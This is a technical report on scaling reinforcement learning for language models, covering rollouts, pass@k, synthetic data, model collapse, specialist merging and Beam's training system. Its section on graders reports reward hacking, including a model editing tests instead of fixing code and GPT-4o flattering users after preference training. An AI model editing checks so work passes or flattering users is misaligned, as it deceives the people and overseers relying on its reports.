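The exponents had the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and field that He and colleagues tested. The table understates the difference, because only the third row required more rollout tokens in total. At equal compute, the exponent for rollouts fell to 0.07 or 0.08. The researchers defend the order of the exponents but not their exact values, which varied between settings.

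In the mathematics experiments, environments differed only in details such as whether the code interpreter kept its memory between calls. In the software and app experiments, they could be entirely different code repositories or applications, and this kind of variety helped most. Using a pool of chips only to repeat the same tasks therefore scales the least valuable of the three quantities.

On long tasks, rollouts can also provide no useful signal because one early mistake ruins the rest, so where a rollout starts can matter more than how many rollouts there are. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves intermediate states of coding tasks and starts new attempts from them instead of from the beginning. With a model of 27 billion weights, this beat standard GRPO by 13.9 points across three benchmarks and shortened each training step by 39.5%.

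### New abilities or greater reliability

A model's pass rate can rise because it solves new problems or because it more often solves those it could already solve. The pass@k test helps separate these by counting a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the test measures reliability, while with hundreds it comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

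Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raises the rate to 60% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. The average chance of solving a problem in a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful in practice, although it can solve only one of the two problems.

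Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the pretrained or instruction-tuned models they started from overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell.

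Lucky guesses could explain some of the pretrained models' success in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The pretrained model solved 25 of these problems on the GSM8K benchmark, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Distillation, by contrast, expanded the range of problems a model could solve, because a stronger teacher supplied solutions that the student would not have found.

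#### Longer training and more rollouts

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes one attempt, ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 updates and 16,000 chip-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of the initial model. But Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, found that a model trained this way stopped improving after about 3,000 updates and then got worse. When they increased rollouts per problem from 16 to 512, its mathematics scores rose again.

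Their explanation is that probabilities must add up to one, so an update that makes the sampled correct answers more likely can take probability away from correct answers that no rollout contained. Larger groups protect rare approaches. If an approach appears in 1% of attempts, going from 16 rollouts to 512 cuts the chance of missing it from 85% to 0.6%. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a single simplified update, and their simulations support it.

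This is the best evidence that a plateau can come from too few rollouts rather than from a limit of the model, and separate chips are well suited to generating more rollouts per problem. Using large groups also nearly doubled throughput, because the generator's chips ran more efficiently. But the demonstration used one small model. Yue and colleagues saw only a slight improvement in pass@k when they went from 8 to 32 rollouts per problem, though that was a much smaller increase in rollouts.

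#### Agents that take many steps

The case that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is stronger when a model has to act, see the result and act again. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 7 billion weights and a search tool, allowing 64 attempts per question. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the model solved 77 of 100 before reinforcement learning and 81 after. On mathematics without tools, it solved 84 both before and after. Ordinary training on worked examples of the same search questions reduced the number solved to 73.

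The trained model solved five questions that the initial model missed but missed one that the initial model solved, so its gain of four questions could easily be chance. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader support. Across four kinds of interactive task, its trained models stayed ahead of the initial models as the number of attempts grew.

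The trained models were better than the initial models at recovering from mistakes, but they did not choose better individual actions overall. When both continued from a state that already contained an error, the trained model succeeded in 38.5% of attempts at a coding task and the initial model in 22.9%. When both chose an action from the same intermediate state, the trained model made the better choice in 46.8% of cases in the coding task and 42.8% in a navigation game.

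This suggests how both sides can be right. The pretrained model may plausibly take each action in a successful rollout, but be so unlikely to take them all in sequence that no practical number of attempts would produce the rollout. Reinforcement learning then enables the model to complete a new task without teaching it any new individual step. On short mathematics problems, where there are fewer steps to combine and no feedback along the way, it mostly makes the model more reliable.

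#### What this implies for the pretrained model

If Yue and colleagues are right, the pretrained model sets the limit, and more rollouts can only bring the success rate of single attempts closer to it. That still leaves much room for improvement, because in their tests the trained models' success rate in one attempt was more than 40 points below the initial model's in 256 attempts. Going beyond the limit would require better pretraining or a stronger teacher. If the replies are right, developers can raise the limit with larger groups and longer interactive tasks, which makes pooled generators more useful.

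The results of reinforcement learning also depend on a model's pretraining. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion weights, using different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion weights, trained on mathematics, showed the same pattern.

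Shen and colleagues found evidence in the same models both for and against the idea that more reinforcement learning keeps raising capability. For success in one attempt, the best share of the total training budget to use on reinforcement learning increased as the budget grew. For a chess model with 20 million weights, it rose from 5% to 32%. With 16 attempts, the larger models gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, and more pretraining often helped more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

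### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Zhu and colleagues also found that the advantage of trained agents shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when agents could take only a few turns. Ord similarly argues that reinforcement learning improves reasoning models partly by teaching them to reason better, but mostly by letting them make use of much longer reasoning.

The first piece of evidence is a comparison of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Ord thinks likely came from Sonnet 3.6. The reasoning model was only slightly better when their answers were equally long. Most of its advantage appeared when it used about 30 times as many tokens.

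Ord used OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models to estimate that training compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the effect of a 100-fold increase in inference compute. For o1, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME competition from about 20% to 80%, whereas 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. A later chart shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training from o1 to o3. On other benchmarks, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning.

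These returns looked attractive while reinforcement learning was cheap. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, doing ten times more of it raises the total training cost by 9%, but once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord wrote in November 2025 that developers could perhaps afford another 10-fold or 100-fold increase, after which further gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

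The evidence for the slope is limited. It comes mostly from one company's models and one competition, read off charts that omit absolute amounts of compute. Successive models may also differ in more than their reinforcement learning. The ScaleRL experiments show that the slope and the ceiling depend on the training recipe and the model, so o1's curve may not apply to later systems. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a large run that had not reached a plateau, although the gains from INTELLECT-2's distributed run were modest.

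Dividing the credit between training and longer reasoning is also partly arbitrary, because each makes the other more valuable. Ord acknowledges that the additional tokens would have helped much less without the training. But the comparison is useful to a developer deciding how to use spare chips, because the same generators can produce either rollouts for training or longer answers for users.

Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving with larger budgets, but each tenfold increase eventually helped less than the one before. Past a certain point, starting a fresh attempt worked better than continuing the old one. If raising a model's maximum capability requires pooled chips to produce ever longer rollouts, training will have the same problem.

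### The supply of tasks and graders

Extra chips can produce more rollouts only if there are tasks to run them on, and large runs go through tasks quickly. The longest ScaleRL run used 2,048 rollouts per update, with 16 for each problem, so over 7,400 updates it drew a problem about 947,000 times. Its training set contained only 52,000 problems, so it would have used each one about 18 times on average.

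Other published figures are even smaller. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of reinforcement learning for Qwen3, followed by a larger stage that covered more than 20 fields. In He and colleagues' experiments, 128 software environments came from only 11 repositories. Counting environments without checking how different they are can therefore be misleading about the supply.

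A fixed set of tasks also becomes less useful as the model improves. The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed. With 16 rollouts per group, this happens 19% of the time when the model solves a problem at a 90% rate, and 85% of the time at a 99% rate. ScaleRL permanently drops problems once their pass rate reaches 90%, which avoids wasted generation but shrinks the training set. *How to scale RL* predicts that a shortage of harder problems will hold back open research, since models with 8 billion weights can solve most problems in sets like this one after simple training on worked solutions.

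Developers can replace tasks that no longer help a model improve. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates computers, the developers identified each version's weak areas and updated the tasks before training the next. Performance rose over successive versions, but the model, the tasks and the infrastructure all grew at the same time, so the results do not show how much the new tasks contributed.

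Models can also write tasks and environments, so generator chips could relieve some of the shortage. He and colleagues estimated how much synthetic material they could add before performance began to collapse. The limit was about 9.4 synthetic environments for each real one, compared with 3.4 for tasks and 1.4 for rollouts. They attribute the difference to how strongly each is constrained by something outside the model. An environment is software that either runs or fails, while a model can write a plausible task that has no correct solution.

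#### When the grader rewards the wrong behaviour

A task is useful only if its grader recognises success. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing what the designer intended. Patel and AJ describe how Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests instead of fixing the program. In an older experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so the arm learned to turn the block upside down.

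Grader errors are especially harmful on hard tasks because real successes are rare. If a policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of the failures, about two thirds of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. Using more rollouts averages out random noise in the gradient, but it doesn't remove this error. It also makes it more likely that some rollouts will exploit the grader's flaw, and each update makes that behaviour more common.

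Judge models need written criteria, and OpenAI worked with more than 260 physicians to write them for medical answers. Grading with judge models makes many more tasks available for training but introduces less predictable errors. Patel and AJ attribute an episode of GPT-4o flattering its users partly to reinforcement learning on user preferences, in which users rewarded agreeable answers and the model learned to give them.

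Anthropic reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer reward signals and monitoring during training. Such work takes skilled people and repeated trials. Environments for long tasks also have to respond quickly, recover from crashes and keep the model from tampering with them, often for hours. Most run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so a developer who pools GPUs still needs other machines, engineers and tasks to keep the GPUs doing useful work.

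## Experiments on synthetic data and on merging separately trained models

Besides supplying rollouts to a single trainer, pooled chips can generate text for a later training run or train several specialist models in parallel for a developer to merge into one. Neither job needs frequent communication between sites, but both end in a training run whose updates must happen one after another.

### How models produce training text

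The most common way to make synthetic data for pretraining is to have a model rewrite web pages. The model receives a page and a prompt specifying a style, such as an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers, and the developer mixes the results with ordinary web text. For *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), an open model with a trillion weights, the developers split long documents into segments, had a model rewrite the segments in order, and joined the results. They then compared the meaning of each new passage with its source.

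Another method is to write problems together with a way of checking the answers. The problems are usually based on real material, which keeps them varied. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), for example, turns pretraining documents into mathematics problems. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes two such processes for agents. For web search, a program starts from a known entity, links it to a growing network of facts and obscures some of the details. Longer chains of facts make harder questions, and the answers are already known because the program built the questions from them. For command-line work, Xiaomi turned posts from programming forums into tasks with tests, confirmed that each environment installed properly, and filtered the tasks by difficulty and reliability, which left about 30,000.

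A developer can also use rejection sampling, which means having a model write many solutions to each problem and keeping only those that pass a check. Kimi presents its synthetic agent tasks as a basis for doing this on a large scale. Rejection sampling takes by far the most computing power of the three methods, because the developer may discard most of the text.

### What the text costs

A teacher with 100 billion active weights needs about 200 billion operations to write one token. Training a student with 10 billion weights on that token takes about 60 billion. Writing therefore takes 3.3 times as much arithmetic as training, and 13 times as much if the developer discards three of every four samples. In general, for a teacher with *N*_T active weights, a student with *N*_S and a share *a* of tokens kept:

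**writing ÷ training = *N*_T ÷ (3 × *a* × *N*_S)**

The last column converts this ratio to chip-hours, assuming 5% utilisation for writing and 30% for training, as in the earlier example.

| Teacher's active weights | Student's active weights | Share kept | Ratio in arithmetic | Ratio in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 billion | 100% | 3.3 | 20 |
| 100 billion | 10 billion | 25% | 13 | 80 |
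| 100 billion | 10 billion | 1% | 333 | 2,000 |
| 8 billion | 10 billion | 100% | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| 8 billion | 100 billion | 100% | 0.03 | 0.16 |

These figures assume that one student model trains on each token once. Reusing the text for several students or several passes lowers the ratio proportionally. A rewriting model must also process the source page, which takes about as much arithmetic as generating a page of the same length, but at much higher utilisation.

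A developer can therefore use a lot of computing power to produce training data without enlarging the run that trains on it. That run is still limited in size, but better text makes each update more useful.

### How much rewritten text improves pretraining

*BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports the largest gains. The researchers trained models on 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic text from various sources, then averaged their accuracy over 14 benchmarks. These are the results for models with 8 billion weights trained on 180 billion tokens:

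| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web text only (RedPajama) | 56.6% |
| With textbooks, posts and stories written by a model (Cosmopedia) | 58.6% |
| With rewritten web text from Nvidia (Nemotron-Synth) | 61.1% |
| With rewritten web text from BeyondWeb | 63.7% |

The model needed 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb's text to match the result of 180 billion tokens of web text, a 7.7-fold reduction. At 4 million tokens per batch, that would cut the number of updates from 45,000 to 5,800. A developer who cannot make the updates faster would gain as much from this as from a much larger cluster.

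The saving probably overstates the benefit of rewriting alone. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, rewrote carefully selected pages and compared the results with lightly filtered web text. The saving relative to Nvidia's synthetic text was 2.7-fold.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of rewriting from the effect of selection. The researchers trained models with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, starting from the same 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text. Training on that text twice gave 45.5% accuracy, while training on it once along with a rewritten version gave 49.2%. Training on 20 billion tokens of distinct natural text gave only 46.2%. However, the rewriting model had been trained on far more text than these models, so it may have added knowledge as well as changing the style.

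For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of synthetic text was usually near 30%. The web text in this comparison was unfiltered too, and the study measured loss rather than performance on tasks.

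The results for training larger models are mixed. BeyondWeb's advantage over web text stayed close to seven points for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, high shares of synthetic text worked less well for larger models, and the benefit of adding model-written textbooks shrank as model size increased. Neither study tested models close to the size of today's leading ones.

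#### Why rewriting needs relatively few chips

Larger rewriting models helped surprisingly little. In *BeyondWeb*'s tests, models trained on text from rewriters with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights reached accuracies of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Kang and colleagues saw a clear gain from 3 to 8 billion weights but none from 8 to 70 billion, and for encyclopedia-style text the largest rewriter did worse.

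Writing more versions of the same text also has diminishing returns. The Kimi Team continued training an early version of its model on encyclopedia text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy, ten passes over one rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. The first rewriting added 3.6 points, and the other nine added about 1.5 in total. The team rewrote its other large collections at most twice each.

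Suppose a model with 8 billion active weights rewrites one third of the training text for a student model with 100 billion. Generating that text takes less than 1% as much arithmetic as the training run, or about 5% as many chip-hours under the utilisation figures above. Rewriting therefore takes little compute to improve pretraining, but it would leave most of a large pool of chips idle. Generating solutions to hard problems with low success rates could occupy far more chips.

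Variety matters more as the amount of text grows. In *BeyondWeb*'s longer runs, text in a single question-and-answer style helped early but added little later, while text in many styles kept helping. In runs with 1 billion weights and a trillion tokens, some models trained on the less varied text began to get worse.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation trains on text generated by the previous one, an effect called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one document out of a million, a sample of a million generated documents has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model trained only on a sample without the fact cannot recover it.

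Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers normally keep their real data. They analysed a simple linear model in which each generation adds random error. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces the old. If developers instead add the new data to the old, generation *n* supplies only 1/*n* of the total and adds 1/*n*² as much error as the first generation. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

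Others then argued that even a 1% share of synthetic text could do harm. Kang and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this as a general rule, since mixes with rewritten web text showed no sign of decline. Textbooks that a model wrote from scratch fitted the warnings better, because training on them alone raised the loss noticeably, and a mix containing one third textbooks did better than web text only after about 20 billion tokens. The experiments covered a single generation, though, so they do not rule out a slower decline over several.

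Developers still take the risk of collapse seriously. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes filters that reduce it by removing mass-produced and templated pages from web data. Developers can control text they generate and label themselves more easily than unlabelled model output collected from the web.

### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

A student model can surpass its teacher if something other than the teacher adds information. When the teacher rewrites existing pages, the source pages supply that information. *BeyondWeb* compared four rewriting models and found that the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text, although the differences were small.

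When synthetic data consists of solutions to problems, the information comes from the checker, which identifies the correct attempts. If a teacher model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, at least one of 32 attempts succeeds 97% of the time. A student model trained only on the successes may learn to solve such problems on the first attempt, which the teacher usually cannot do. As in reinforcement learning, this works only if the teacher sometimes succeeds and the checker rejects plausible mistakes.

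Building a problem can also be easier than solving it, as with Xiaomi's search questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, argues that generated data need not share the teacher's limits even without a check. Many of its methods rely on variety and real source material rather than on verifying the final answer. However, the developers also report that their model improved when they switched to newer teachers, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the quality of the teacher evidently still mattered.

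### Generating data on volunteers' chips

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, ran two public projects in 2025 that used volunteers' chips to generate reasoning data. SYNTHETIC-1 collected about two million solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and SYNTHETIC-2 collected about four million from an updated version of that model. In SYNTHETIC-2, contributors whose GPUs were too small for the whole model could each run some of its layers.

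Such a project needs to check that each contributor ran the right model, since a contributor might save effort by running a smaller one. In Prime Intellect's method, TOPLOC, the contributor's chip records a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results. A checker can then process the finished text in parallel and compare fingerprints, which is much faster than generating the text again. The right model can still produce a wrong solution, so the project also needs to check solutions using tests, known answers or a judge model.

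The volumes are small compared with pretraining. If each solution had 10,000 tokens, SYNTHETIC-2 would have produced 40 billion tokens using about 3 × 10^21 operations. By the usual estimate, pretraining the larger DeepSeek-V4 model on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 operations, more than 3,000 times as many. The two projects show that scattered chips can do this work, but don't show whether they can do it at the scale of a leading laboratory.

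Interruptions to the chips can also bias the data. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that restarting interrupted answers from scratch favours short answers, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. If interruptions come at random, once an hour on average, a 10-minute answer has an 85% chance of finishing without one, while a 60-minute answer has only a 37% chance. DeepSeek avoids the bias by saving every token as the model writes it and resuming from the last one saved.

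### How merging works

Synthetic text moves work out of the training run, but merging goes further and divides the training itself. A developer makes several copies of one model and trains each with reinforcement learning on a different subject, such as mathematics or software engineering. The copies need no contact with one another. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe how Xiaomi then combines them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

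1. The student starts from the same weights as the specialists did and writes its own rollouts on tasks from all subjects.
2. A program sends each rollout to the specialist for that subject, which acts as the teacher.
3. The teacher reads the rollout and calculates how probable it would have found each token.
4. The trainer moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In the simplest version, each token has its own advantage:

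**advantage = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)**

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is +1.10. If those probabilities are 50% and 5%, the advantage is −2.30. The student gets this feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often provides only one result per rollout. Learning from its own rollouts also lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes, which a teacher's solutions would not contain.

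The teachers add little work because they only read finished rollouts. Ma and colleagues ran each teacher as a separate service and found almost no effect on training time. Adding specialists does not increase this work. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes merging twelve specialists into a model with 250 billion weights, explains that each rollout goes to only one teacher, so the total work depends on the number of rollouts.

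### Merging compared with other ways of combining skills

Ma and colleagues tested the main alternatives in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, using a model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active. On their scale, 0 is the starting model's performance and 1 is the performance of the specialist model for each subject.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Distillation on the student's own rollouts | 0.94 |
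| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 0.88 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.86 |
| Training on stored rollouts from the specialists | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

Distillation also gave the most even results, recovering 91 to 95% of each specialist's gain. However, it did only modestly better than a single reinforcement learning run on all subjects together, and that run scored slightly higher on one of the two mathematics tests.

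The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by avoiding communication. Training on stored rollouts requires no weight synchronisation, and adding up weight changes requires only one transfer from each specialist and no further training. Both methods recovered more than 80% of the gain on average. The loss was larger on hard tasks such as software engineering, where training on stored rollouts closed only 65% of the gap.

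Distillation reached its best level in instruction following and software engineering after about 25,000 to 30,000 rollouts per subject, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for the joint run. The distillation count leaves out the rollouts that trained the specialists, so distillation did not necessarily use less computing power overall. The advantage is that specialists can train at the same time, in different places and with different settings, and a failure in one run does not disturb the others.

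### From MiMo-V2-Flash to DeepSeek-V4 and Beam

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* introduced the method in a model with 309 billion weights. The merged student scored 94.1% on AIME 2025, up from 89.3% before merging and slightly above its mathematics teacher's 93.9%. In software engineering it rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, just short of the teacher's 74.2%. On BrowseComp, a web search test, it reached 45.4% against the teacher's 51.7%, closing only a third of the gap between them. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%.

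DeepSeek adopted the method for a model with 1.6 trillion weights, entirely replacing the previous version's joint reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. Judging only the token that the student chose gave noisy and often unstable updates, so DeepSeek instead compared the student's and the specialist's probabilities for every possible next token.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as other models that combine specialists. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 adds rewards for correct results to the teachers' feedback so that no single teacher limits the student.

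The full comparison makes it harder to place teachers far from the trainer. A vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so DeepSeek sends the teacher's last internal state for each position, and the trainer reconstructs the probabilities from it. With 5,120 two-byte numbers per state, the earlier example of 41 million tokens per update would still require sending about 420 GB. The simpler version sends only one probability for each chosen token, or 0.16 GB in total, so it suits distant teachers better, though its updates are noisier.

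#### Gains and losses in Beam

Reflection's Beam has the most detailed published comparison between a merged model and its teachers. One teacher specialised in reasoning and agent tasks, and the other in helpfulness, safety and conversation. The student first trained on stored examples from both teachers, but this did not recover their full performance. It then trained on its own rollouts, using 4,096 per update. For tasks that needed both kinds of skill, a randomly chosen teacher judged each rollout.

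The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares the student with its teachers on 15 benchmarks. The student beat the better of the listed teacher scores on 11 and fell short on four. These are some of the larger differences in each direction:

| Benchmark | Better listed teacher | Merged student |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service with tools) | 26.0 | 35.1 |
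| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 77.7 | 80.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | 40.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 36.1 | 35.2 |

The gain in customer service may be smaller than it looks, because the table lists only the conversational teacher's score, while the agent teacher supervised much of the training on tool use. The merge also improved one software engineering result but worsened the other. Still, the results overall are good evidence that a merge can keep nearly all of what two specialists learned, and sometimes combine it usefully.

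### Where merged models fall short

A distilled model can match its teacher on tasks close to its training and still get worse at others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled various teachers into a model with 8 billion weights. The students reached 96 to 103% of their teachers' scores on benchmarks close to the training tasks, but on harder mathematics they scored 2 to 16% below the model they had started from.

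Part of this gap follows from how the researchers sorted the benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as close to the training tasks only if all three specialists had kept at least 97% of the starting model's score on it, so at least one specialist had fallen below that level on every test in the other group. But even with a larger teacher that was generally better than the starting model, distillation on narrow data left the student 3.7% below its starting point on the harder tests. Using a better teacher together with broader data removed the loss.

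Combining skills within one task was harder still. Wang and colleagues used separate teachers to train a student model in coding and in using long documents. The student improved on all three tests of the individual skills, but did no better than before on coding tasks with long documents. Across three such combinations, students scored 18 to 24% below the best teacher.

Reflection tested Beam for the same weakness by placing hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations, and found no significant decline. Beam's training covered far more kinds of tasks, some of them using both teachers, which may explain the difference. A developer who merges specialists therefore has to include tasks that combine their subjects, and also needs environments and graders for them.

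### How far merging gets past a single update stage

The earlier cap on useful rollouts in progress, *B* × *K* ÷ *a*, applies to a single policy. Twelve specialists are twelve policies, each with its own trainer, so the cap in the earlier example rises from 328,000 rollouts to about 3.9 million. If each specialist takes four weeks to train and the merge takes one, training them in parallel and merging them takes five weeks, compared with 48 weeks to train the subjects one after another. Sites can be far apart during those four weeks because they don't need to exchange gradients.

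Merging separately trained models works best when they specialize in different subjects. Ten mathematics specialists trained on the same tasks would mostly learn the same things, and merging them would not replace a longer run in mathematics. Published merges have used between two and about a dozen teachers. Dividing the work too finely also has a drawback, because skills can carry over between subjects and other specialists can benefit from that progress only after the merge. Xiaomi, for example, found that reinforcement learning on about 120,000 coding environments also improved mathematics and general reasoning.

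The merge is a single run with one trainer. Its rollouts can come from many sites, but Li, Ju and Voigt (2026), in *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training*, report that this kind of distillation works only when policy lag is small, so generators need new weights often. All the specialists also start from the same pretrained model, and better merging does not enlarge the pretraining run that produced it.

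Developers can repeat the cycle by training new specialists from the merged student, as Xiaomi proposes. Ma and colleagues report benefits from several rounds. A round cannot finish until the slowest specialist is trained and the models are merged, so the rounds are another sequence of steps that extra chips cannot run in parallel. This sequence is much shorter than thousands of updates. A developer would still need to compare this method with one large joint run of equal total computing power to know how much capability the additional trainers add.

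## Measurements from large training systems

Reflection trained Beam's specialist in reasoning and agent tasks, one of the merged model's two teachers, in one of the largest reinforcement learning runs that any developer has described in detail. The run used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for roughly four weeks. Calculations have to assume how long chips wait and how much of their output the trainer uses, but Reflection and the operators of several other systems have measured both.

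### How Beam's system worked

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model with 501 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token. At its largest, the system had 1,920 chips in the trainer and 8,576 in the generator. The ratio of generator chips to trainer chips ranged from 3.9 to 5.4 as Reflection resized the trainer, close to the 5 to 1 in the earlier 32-billion-weight example. Twelve jobs processed more than 80 million rollouts. Reflection's headline figure of over 100 million rollouts also includes trial runs and the later merging step.

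Reflection says the system could have 110,000 rollouts in progress at once, or about 13 for each generator chip. That figure was probably a peak. Eighty million rollouts in four weeks is about 33 per second, so if the average rollout took 20 minutes, about 40,000 would typically be in progress at once.

Half of Reflection's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. In about one in five updates, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. Reflection therefore used asynchronous training with in-flight weight updates. The system discarded rollouts that missed a task-dependent deadline and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished.

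#### Admission control

The trainer has to wait if too few rollouts are in progress, but if there are too many, finished rollouts become outdated before it can use them. Beam's control software therefore limited how many rollouts could start and how many finished ones could wait. Reflection raised the limit when the trainer ran short of rollouts and lowered it when they piled up or policy lag increased.

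The right limit changed with the mix of tasks and the length of rollouts, so the engineers had to keep adjusting it. In a test before the main run, they found that starting more rollouts than the generator could handle made each one slower without increasing total output. The limit also did not strictly cap policy lag, because a long rollout could last through any number of updates.

#### Sending the weights

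Reflection sent new weights to the generator after every update. Each copy of the model in the generator paused, fetched the weights from the trainer's memory or from another copy that already had them, checked them and resumed. Passing weights from copy to copy reduced the load on the trainer. The copies could switch at different times, and the system did not have to save the weights to disk and reload them.

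An update took 12 seconds. At two bytes per weight, the model is about 1 TB, so sending a full copy in that time requires about 670 gigabits per second. Reflection's network provided 400 gigabits per second for each chip, and several chips shared each copy. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the same transfer would take more than 13 minutes, slightly longer than the median rollout.

#### Where the policy lag came from

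The system recorded which version of the policy generated each token. On average, tokens were five versions old when the trainer used them. Reflection also used these records to divide the lag into four parts: changes of version within a rollout, differences between rollouts in the same group, differences between groups for the same task, and the remaining delay before training. Differences between rollouts in the same group were the largest part.

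GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so a rollout that finishes in ten minutes cannot get an advantage until enough of its group has finished. It becomes stale while it waits. If 2% of rollouts take more than an hour and are spread randomly across groups, a group of 16 has a 28% chance of containing at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because slow rollouts tend to come from the same hard tasks. Extra generator chips would not make slow rollouts finish sooner, but deadlines and smaller groups would shorten the wait.

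Reflection also used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to compare the trainer's probabilities with the generator's. Just after a restart, when the rollouts came from the current weights, the divergence was 0.000087 per token. Its median over the run was 0.00022, so lag more than doubled the divergence. For differences this small, the variance of the log importance ratio is about twice the divergence. By the earlier formula, weighting whole 10,000-token rollouts by their full importance ratios would therefore leave an effective sample size of about 1%. Correcting tokens separately is thus important even when the lag is modest.

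Training nevertheless remained stable, and gradient sizes stayed within a narrow range. This is encouraging because Beam is much larger than the models in the collapse experiments, but an average lag of five is too small to test the limits of asynchronous training.

#### Reading took much of the generator's time

Agents send their growing conversation back to the model at every turn. The generator's KV cache covered more than 94% of this text, but for much of the run the generator still processed more new input tokens than it wrote. Weight updates caused some of this processing. A response in progress could keep its old cache, but the generator reprocessed the whole conversation with the new weights before the next turn. More frequent updates therefore reduce policy lag but make the generator reprocess more text.

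#### Failures and distance

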